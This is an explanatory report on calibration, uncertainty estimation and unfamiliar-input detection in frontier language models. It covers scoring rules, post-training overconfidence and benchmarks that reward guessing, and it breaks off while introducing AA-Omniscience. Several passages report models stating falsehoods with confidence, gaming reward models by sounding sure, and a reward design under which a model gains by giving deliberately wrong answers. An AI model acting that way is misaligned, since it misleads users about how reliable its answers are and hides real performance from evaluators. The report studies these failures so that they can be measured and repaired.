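# Calibrated uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection in frontier AI: why they are costly, and what has been spent on them

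## Calibration, uncertainty, unfamiliar inputs and explanation: what each asks of a model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It is a very large neural network trained on text, and often on images and sound, to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones, so people who act on its answers need another way to tell them apart. Researchers have pursued four goals that would help. The first is calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The second is uncertainty quantification, which includes any method of estimating numerically how likely an output is to be wrong. The third is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs that differ from the training data in a way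 that makes the model's behaviour unreliable. The fourth is explainability, which means giving people a reason for an output. The related field of interpretability is the search for the internal computation that produced the output.

Weather forecasters worked on part of this problem long before AI researchers did. While at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950) proposed a score for probability forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, and machine learning researchers still use it. AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing unintended harm, took up the problem in the 2010s. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) included a section on models that receive data unlike their training data. For example, a speech recognition system trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and often assigns high confidence to its mistakes. Hendrycks,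 Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, listed anomaly detection and calibration as open research problems because human operators have to judge when to override a model. By June 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had published an explainer for policy readers, Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*.

### Putting a number on calibration

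The exact definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Nobody can compute this from a finite sample, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two answers share exactly the same value. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts n answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the share of right answers and the average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

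ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The best possible expected calibration error is zero. Binning can hide miscalibration, because overconfidence and underconfidence inside one bin cancel out. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any single bin.

Two older measures grade each answer separately. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence that the model attached to it. As *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) sets them out, with lower values better, they are

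Brier score = (y − q)²

Log score = −[y · ln q + (1 − y) · ln(1 − q)]

Evaluators average the Brier score or the log score over many answers. The two differ mainly in how they penalize confident errors. A wrong answer at 99% confidence adds a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score, close to the maximum of 1 per answer, and 4.6 under the log score, which has no maximum. Among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open grades its forecasters by the Brier score and Metaculus by the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

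Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Some simple rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster believes an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the penalty is the distance |y − q|. Reporting 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.48 and reporting 100% gives 0.40, so she does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the same reports give 0.24 and 0.40, so the honest report is better. This holds for any belief p. The expected Brier penalty for a report q is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope in q is 2(q − p), which is zero only where q equals p, so the penalty is lowest there.

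ECE alone is not enough, as an invented example shows. Three models give the same answers to twenty questions. Each gets nine of the first ten right and three of the other ten, for an accuracy of 60%. The models differ only in the confidence they assign to each answer.

| Model | Confidence on first ten (9 right) | Confidence on other ten (3 right) | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
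| Flat | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Sorting | 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.23 |

The flat model and the sorting model are both perfectly calibrated on these questions, so ECE does not distinguish them, but a user would get different results from them. Suppose a right answer gains her one point and a wrong answer loses her three. Acting on an answer is then worthwhile only if it has a better than 75% chance of being right. This figure is called the correctness threshold, the probability above which answering scores better than abstention (declining to answer). With the flat model, she can act on all twenty answers, of which 12 are right and 8 are wrong, and lose 12 points overall, or act on none and score zero. With the sorting model, she acts on only the first ten answers and gains 6 points. The overconfident model would lead her to act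 on all twenty and lose 12.

The Brier and log scores measure both how closely a model's stated probabilities match its accuracy and how well they separate good answers from bad ones. ECE measures only the first. Because the Brier score combines the two, a middling score alone does not show which one is lacking.

A model's accuracy does not show how well it does on any of these measures. Guo and colleagues compared an early 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on a standard set of images. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. During one stretch of the larger network's training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log score on them got worse. These results describe image classifiers of that time, not every large network. A 2021 comparison summarised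 in *VOLTA* (2026) found that some newer designs were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

### Missing knowledge and open questions

A model may be uncertain because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the question itself involves chance, is ambiguous or has several valid answers (aleatoric uncertainty). More data could remove only the epistemic kind.

An obscure birthday is a good example of epistemic uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong; his birthday is in autumn. Each answer was a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. The question is clear, and one document containing the date would have answered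 it. Without such a document, a calibrated model would have a confidence of about 1 in 365 in any date it gave.

The request "Name a prime number between 20 and 30" has two valid answers, 23 and 29, and a model with a perfect grasp of arithmetic might well give each of them half the time. More training data would not, and should not, settle the choice. This model's answers vary even though they are always right, so a method that treats variation as a sign of doubt will wrongly flag its answers as unreliable. Wording creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Rudner and Toner point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all correct replies to one question, and that each requires a different prediction about the next word.

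Statisticians have a formula for keeping the two apart. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give it in terms of entropy, a measure of spread that is zero for a single certain answer and one bit for an even split between two:

H[y | x] = E[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x]

Here x is the question, y is the answer and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the spread of answers within each model, averaged over the models that are plausible given the data. The last term, the epistemic part, is the disagreement between those models. If ten plausible models each return a different birthday with complete certainty, the spread within each is zero and all 3.3 bits are disagreement. If each of the ten gives 23 and 29 equal probability, the total is one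 bit and none of it is disagreement.

This works better in theory than on a frontier model. The calculation needs a probability distribution over the parameters, and Liang and colleagues note that large language models have too many parameters for that, and that outsiders often cannot access them. The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also changes with what is measured. When two classes of object overlap on one measurement, uncertainty about which class an object belongs to looks irreducible, or aleatoric, but it turns out to have been epistemic if a second measurement separates them. Some researchers have concluded that language models need entirely new categories. The distinction is still useful because it separates uncertainty that more data could remove from uncertainty that it could not.

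### How the properties come apart

A model can have any one of the four properties and lack the others. The flat model was calibrated and nearly useless, and Kalai and colleagues describe a more extreme case. Their theory uses a weak test of calibration, which takes all the strings of text to which a model gives more than a certain small probability and compares the total probability of that set under the model with its total in the training text. A model that has learned nothing about the language and gives every possible string the same probability passes, because no string exceeds the threshold and both totals are zero.

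Unfamiliarity and error can also occur separately. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* separately requires that a model often perform well on new kinds of data and that it detect when it is performing badly. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings may transcribe a noisy one correctly, with justified high confidence. A detector would still be correct to flag the recording, because the input was unlike the training data. Conversely, the birthday question is ordinary in form, so a detector of strange inputs could let it through, even though all three answers were wrong.

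An explanation does not make an answer true. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that the language models of 2021 produced fluent, grammatical explanations that were entirely fabricated, and that they gave a different explanation when asked again. Even a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer. For example, an engineer might trace exactly how a network arrived at a wrong sum. Conversely, a model's confidence of 80% can be well calibrated without any explanation.

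In practice, though, these properties depend on one another. Evaluators measure calibration on a particular set of questions, and Rudner and Toner stress that it is not guaranteed to hold on data that differ meaningfully from the training data. A confidence figure is therefore most useful to someone who also has some indication of whether their question resembles the ones used to check it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise covers uncertainty, distribution shift (a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on) and explainability in separate chapters, then discusses how such problems interact.

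### Two stages of training and five kinds of cost

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text to produce a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model with demonstrations, human feedback and reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. Pretraining pushes base models towards calibration because it minimises a proper scoring rule, the log score of each next-word prediction. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that post-training tends to reduce hallucination at the expense of that calibration.

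Building the four properties into a model takes extra resources of one or more of five kinds, of which training computation is the most visible. An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much several separately trained models disagree, so an ensemble of five requires training five models. Other methods don't change training but add computation to every answer. To compute semantic entropy, for example, the operator samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups.

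Labelled data is a third requirement, and people have to produce much of it. A probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct, learns from answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen average rate, also needs labelled examples. So do the methods that Guo and colleagues tested for correcting a network's confidence after training.

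The fourth drawback is lost accuracy or coverage (the share of questions a model answers). Dietterich's (2024) lecture slides, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, describe the tradeoff, in which a classifier abstains on some inputs to guarantee high accuracy on the rest. The user of the sorting model made the same tradeoff when she ignored ten answers, three of which were right.

The last item, lost users or revenue, is the hardest to measure. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that reducing hallucination often lowers a model's accuracy score, and that the lower score hinders adoption. They infer this from how benchmarks award points and from an experiment on four frontier models, not from sales or customer records.

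Governments, foundations, companies and investors put money into these problems. Funding is earmarked if its stated purpose is calibration, uncertainty quantification, OOD detection or explainability. A general AI safety grant may fund work on any of the four, or on none.

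## How pretraining produces calibration and post-training weakens it

Developers who pretrain a language model grade its predictions with the log score, which machine learning researchers usually call cross-entropy when they use it as a training loss. If p is the distribution of the training text and p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a string of text x, the loss is

L(p̂) = E[−ln p̂(x)], averaged over strings x drawn from p

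Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that minimising this loss pushes a model towards calibration. Let T be the set of strings above the probability threshold in their weak test of calibration. Multiply the model's probability for every string in T by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the loss is

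dL/ds = p̂(T) − p(T)

The right side is the gap that the weak test measures, and δ is its size. If δ is not zero, some small change in s would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

Suppose a model gives T a total probability of 70%, but only 60% of the training text falls in T. Setting s to about 0.64 brings the model's total down to 60% and lowers the loss by 0.023. A big network can easily make this change because it only has to shift probability from one large group of strings to another, without learning any new facts.

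The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to approximate this rescaling and that training gets close to a local minimum. It also covers only one threshold, so a small δ does not guarantee a small ECE. Experiments suggest that base models are better calibrated than the argument guarantees. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) counted different wordings of the same answer together and found that base models were well calibrated on the meaning of their answers. Size made little difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

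### Why a calibrated base model makes errors

Calibration of this kind has a price. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They divide all plausible strings into a valid set V and an error set E, and imagine a test that asks of each string, "Is this valid?" Half of the test strings come from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can take the test, by labelling a string valid if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their bound is

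error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from both kinds of mistake on the test. The first is labeling an error valid, which happens only when the model gives the error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates a mislabeled error at least twice as often as it appears there. The second is labeling a valid string an error because its probability is too low. Valid strings appear in the test at half their frequency in the training text. A calibrated model gives low-probability strings about the same total probability as the training text does, but the valid ones among them can have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

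The bound can be very tight, as with a birthday that never appears in the training data. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives each one slightly less than 1/364, so it labels every reply an error and gets half the test wrong. With δ at zero, the bound puts its error rate at 99.5% or more, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

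For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate from the training data alone. They define the singleton rate as the fraction of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning is based on Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once to estimate the probability that the next item will be new. Many birthdays mentioned once in the training text imply many others that it never mentions.

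The 20% is approximate, because the full theorem subtracts some corrections. One of them is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the simple version is informative only with a great deal of data. The floor is roughly achievable, because an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with an error rate close to the singleton rate.

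Some errors have causes other than missing facts. Books and articles tend to be mentioned repeatedly, so references to them should have a low singleton rate, yet made-up references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how the network represents such facts. Letter counting is a clearer example. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

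These results apply to base models only. As Kalai and colleagues point out, anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a fixed list of answers with a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system escapes the bound because its δ is large. Suppose every training document about a person's birthday gives a date, and post-training teaches the model to reply "I don't know". That reply has a probability of zero in the training text and one under the model, so δ is 1, its maximum. The model has become badly calibrated by this measure, although its users are better off.

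Losing calibration in this sense therefore does not prove harm. Users care whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a model that often abstains can still meet that standard on the questions it answers.

### Measurements before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration in the user's sense comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI recorded the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A, B, C and D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training, about ten times as high. According to the same report, post-training also led to large gains on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, so the model became more truthful by one measure as its probabilities became less reliable. The calibration results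 cover one exam and a model from March 2023, and they are now mainly of historical interest.

Later researchers repeated the comparison on open models, for which developers release both the base and the post-trained version. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, and one that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, while DPO trains it on pairs of answers to favour the one that a judge preferred. Only the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. Unlike DPO, supervised fine-tuning still minimises the log score, so the training objective seems to matter more than whether a model is trained further.

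Many other open models are overconfident. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) documents this in various post-trained versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports notable overconfidence in all the models it tested, most of them trained with DPO. Some researchers now use the base model to calibrate its post-trained version. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) does this with pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 27 billion parameters.

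There is less evidence on commercial models. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. For newer systems, the best evidence comes from the experiment by Kalai and colleagues on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When wrong answers carried heavy penalties, all four models answered so many questions wrongly that they would have scored higher by never answering. That is clear overconfidence, but the experiment didn't include base models, so it can't show how much of it post-training added.

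All of these figures except the last come from a model's confidence on questions with checkable answers, and researchers often read that confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. Most users never see those probabilities, but they can ask for stated confidence, which is a number or phrase the model writes in its reply. Even small post-trained models do badly at this. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct trivia questions and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 10. It was right 63% of the time, mostly gave ratings of 8 or above, and had an ECE of 0.35. Three other model families had ECEs between 0.28 and 0.53.

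Base models also state their confidence poorly, so post-training is not the only cause of this. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured an ECE of 0.53 for the stated confidence of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The rescaling argument concerns the probabilities a model assigns to strings, so it does not imply that when a base model writes "90%" beside its answers, they will be right nine times in ten.

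Most of these models are one or more generations old, and some flaws disappear in newer ones. According to UA.News' *Новые ИИ-модели почти перестали выдумывать академические ссылки*, a Russian-language summary of a report in *Nature*, researchers retested 50 widely cited traits of language models by running the original prompts on 20 models released since mid-2024. Nearly half of the traits had largely faded, on average about 16 months after publication. Three had grown stronger, including a tendency to approve of users' preferences. UA.News does not name overconfidence among the traits in either group, and the analysis, which appeared in a blog post, has not been peer reviewed. It is a reason to retest old findings about overconfidence on current models, but it does not show that the problem has gone away.

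### How rewards push confidence up

One cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that standard reward models are biased towards answers that state high confidence. A language model trained against such a reward model can raise its score by sounding sure, whether or not its answers improve.

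Reward models may well have picked up their bias towards confident wording from human raters who prefer it, but the bias does not prove this. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite another explanation, that the habit starts in pretraining because the text that models learn from favours confident expressions. The base Qwen model's poor stated confidence fits that explanation better, since no rater had influenced the model.

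*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* also tried to correct the bias by retraining the reward model to favour answers whose confidence matched their correctness. In one comparison, ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.12 on a benchmark where the model answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly, and accuracy fell by about one point. On a benchmark where it answered only about one in ten correctly, ECE fell from 0.87 to 0.80, which leaves the confidence almost worthless. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tried two versions of the correction on trivia questions and measured ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.35 without correction.

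The other cause is a type of reward that needs no human judgement. To train models to reason through mathematics or programming problems, developers commonly give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. *SanSi* (2026) explains why this trains models to give the likeliest answer but not to give it an accurate probability. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and those are the true chances that each is right. If it samples its answers in those proportions, its expected reward is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.46. If it always gives the first answer, its expected reward is 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100%, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time. Under the log score, the original 60/30/10 split would have had the best expected score.

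A right/wrong reward also does not depend on any confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with this reward and asked for its confidence only after training. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but ECE seems to have improved only because the model was right more often. The base model's figures imply an average confidence of about 93%. Training apparently raised this to 100%, since an ECE of 0.37 is exactly what a model with 63% accuracy gets if it claims full confidence in every answer, and the stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. On six datasets outside its training, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

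### Putting a proper scoring rule into the reward

Since the reward ignores confidence, an obvious repair is to make confidence part of it. Damani and colleagues have the model give both an answer and a confidence q, and train it on

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the usual reward and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer at full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer at full confidence costs 1.

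With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. The first term prevents this. With both terms, the expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is highest when q equals p, where it is p². Because p² grows with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence.

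Damani and colleagues prove that the approach works for bounded proper scoring rules, provided the reward for being right has enough weight. The log score is unbounded, and if it replaces the Brier score at the same weight, an honest answer has a negative expected reward whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. The model would then do better to give a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence, which earns zero.

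They trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with one or both of the relevant paragraphs removed, so that the model sometimes lacked the information it needed.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six unfamiliar datasets | ECE, six unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
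| Right/wrong reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the training task, calibration became close to perfect, while accuracy fell by about one point. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26, and accuracy barely changed.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the log score and avoided the cheating problem in another way. Their model gives its answer first, and training then treats that answer as fixed and scores only the confidence, so giving a deliberately bad answer doesn't increase the reward. On trivia questions, this training reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 while its accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe reached a slightly lower ECE on the same questions, but the retrained model was better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

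Newer work varies the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) scores confidence in the reasoning as well as in the final answer. For models that choose among fixed options, *SanSi* subtracts the probability the model gave its chosen option from the usual reward of 1 or 0. The more confident the model was, the less it gains from a right answer and the more it loses from a wrong one. On average, training on this reward has the same effect as minimising the Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two other recent proposals that are not proper scoring rules, and notes that a model trained on them does not necessarily have an incentive to be well calibrated.

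Reinforcement learning isn't always necessary, either. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that when the correct option is known, developers can train directly on a proper scoring rule and reach the same optimum without the random variation from sampling answers. This method suits tasks with a short list of options better than open-ended questions, where a model has to produce an answer before anyone can grade it.

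Unfamiliar questions are a harder test for all these methods. In the HotpotQA experiment, the Brier term cut ECE on the six other datasets from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still poor. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. The trivia-trained Llama model also improved on medical exam questions, where ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but not on a benchmark of everyday common sense, where it went from 0.28 to 0.29. Training a model to report its confidence honestly on one kind of question seems to help on some other kinds, but not reliably.

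The repair takes little compute by the standards of frontier training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues needed seven days on a single Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics processor, for each training run, and their model writes only a few extra words per answer. Damani and colleagues trained a model to analyse its own uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence, which raised its average output on HotpotQA from 92 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 249. When they told the trained model to skip the analysis, its output fell to 113 tokens and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.37 that ordinary training produced.

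Accuracy can drop more than the HotpotQA result suggests. The model trained on mathematics with the Brier term scored 50.9% on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 52.5% with the ordinary reward. A variant that first learned to imitate 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis had the best calibration, but its accuracy on those datasets fell to 43.8%, below that of the base model.

Both methods also need questions whose answers a program can check, which rules out much of what people ask a chatbot. Both teams used models far smaller than frontier models. Damani and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested models with 3 to 9 billion and say they lacked the computing power to test larger ones.

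## How benchmarks reward guessing

AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and websites called leaderboards rank the models by score. Training a frontier model to decline when it does not know the answer would lower its scores on most benchmarks.

In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. Most benchmarks would give each of these made-up answers a zero, the same score as "I don't know".

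### Why guessing always pays

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, and the grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Then

expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score for abstaining = 0

When wrong answers and blanks both score zero, answering is better than abstaining if the answer has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes, because if there are finitely many plausible answers and one of them is right, at least one must have a probability above zero. On an exam with four options per question, a model that knows half the answers can expect 62.5% if it guesses the rest and 50% if it leaves them blank. Pretraining leaves every model with gaps in its knowledge, so models face this choice often.

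Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts more than about a twelfth of a point, GPT-5-mini scores higher. GPT-5-mini also didn't know less than o4-mini. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%.

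Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by four popular leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". Two of these, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice exams without such an option. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems, gives a broken fix the same score as an admission of uncertainty. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with issues such as factual errors or hallucinations, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

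Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Some tests do reward abstention. HELM, a large collection of evaluations and the source of one of the leaderboards, includes questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell, but its flagship leaderboard leaves them out. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and in mid-2025 that error was above 70% for most models. This measure doesn't discourage guessing itself, because a wrong answer given at 0% confidence counts as perfectly calibrated.

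### Putting a price on wrong answers

Examiners of human students have long discouraged guessing by deducting marks for errors. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Answering then has a positive expected score only if

p − L(1 − p) > 0, which means p > L / (1 + L)

The right side is the correctness threshold t. Solving for the penalty gives

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% therefore needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. Examiners can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. If an abstention gets 75% credit, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has a better than 75% chance of being right.

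No single threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented capacity limit for a lift does more harm than an invented acronym. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Under the usual closed rubric, the model has to infer how much a mistake matters. An open rubric lets evaluators reuse an existing benchmark at several thresholds and see whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty for errors rises.

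Using many thresholds also recovers a measure from the previous section. Suppose a model with confidence q answers whenever q is above t and otherwise abstains, and let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

qy + (1 − q²)/2 = ½ [1 + y − (y − q)²]

Apart from the constants, this is the combination of correctness and Brier score that Damani and colleagues used as a training reward. Testing at one threshold checks only whether a model's confidence is on the right side of it, while testing at many thresholds comes close to grading the confidence itself, without requiring the model to state a number.

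### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether a technique that reduces hallucination would look worthwhile under each kind of scoring. In February 2026 they asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using default settings. The technique was a consistency check in which each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The first answer was kept if they agreed and replaced with "I don't know" if they didn't.

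The table gives the results under the closed rubric. The error figures are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1, so rounding may make them off by a point.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
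| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every right answer it lost. On all four models, it would benefit anyone for whom a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good. But it lowered accuracy on every model, by 3 to 13 points, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject it.

The researchers then repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question. These are average scores per question, with a right answer worth 1.

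| Model | Penalty 0, no check | Penalty 0, with check | Penalty 1, no check | Penalty 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Now the check helps every model at both penalties, and it also helped at penalties of 3 and 9. However, part of the improvement at zero penalty comes from a change in the technique. Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The open rubric helps by indicating whether the model should abstain or pick an answer.

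Penalizing errors makes the check worthwhile even when the model isn't told about the penalty. If each error had lost a point under the closed rubric, GPT-5 would have scored 0.05 without the check and 0.28 with it. Stating the penalty also helps without the check. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.07 to 0.14. The check raised each model's score by about as much when the penalty was hidden. Adding a sentence to the prompt takes far less compute than generating a second answer and comparing the two. But stating the penalty didn't prevent the overconfidence described in the previous section, which appeared at penalties of 3 and 9.

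Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be. A model could learn to follow a stated threshold perfectly and still guess when no one states one. Their three-way grading also has no category for a hedged reply such as "I would guess", which is often the most useful one. Their central claim, that developers optimise for benchmark scores and so end up with models that guess, is based on general knowledge of how developers work. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, so they are well placed to know, but they don't cite any internal decisions.

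### AA-Omniscience and the two ways to score it

One widely followed company has already put a penalty for errors into its rankings. Artificial Analysis tests models independently of their developers. Its researchers, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A language model agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in April 2026. The main result is a net score:

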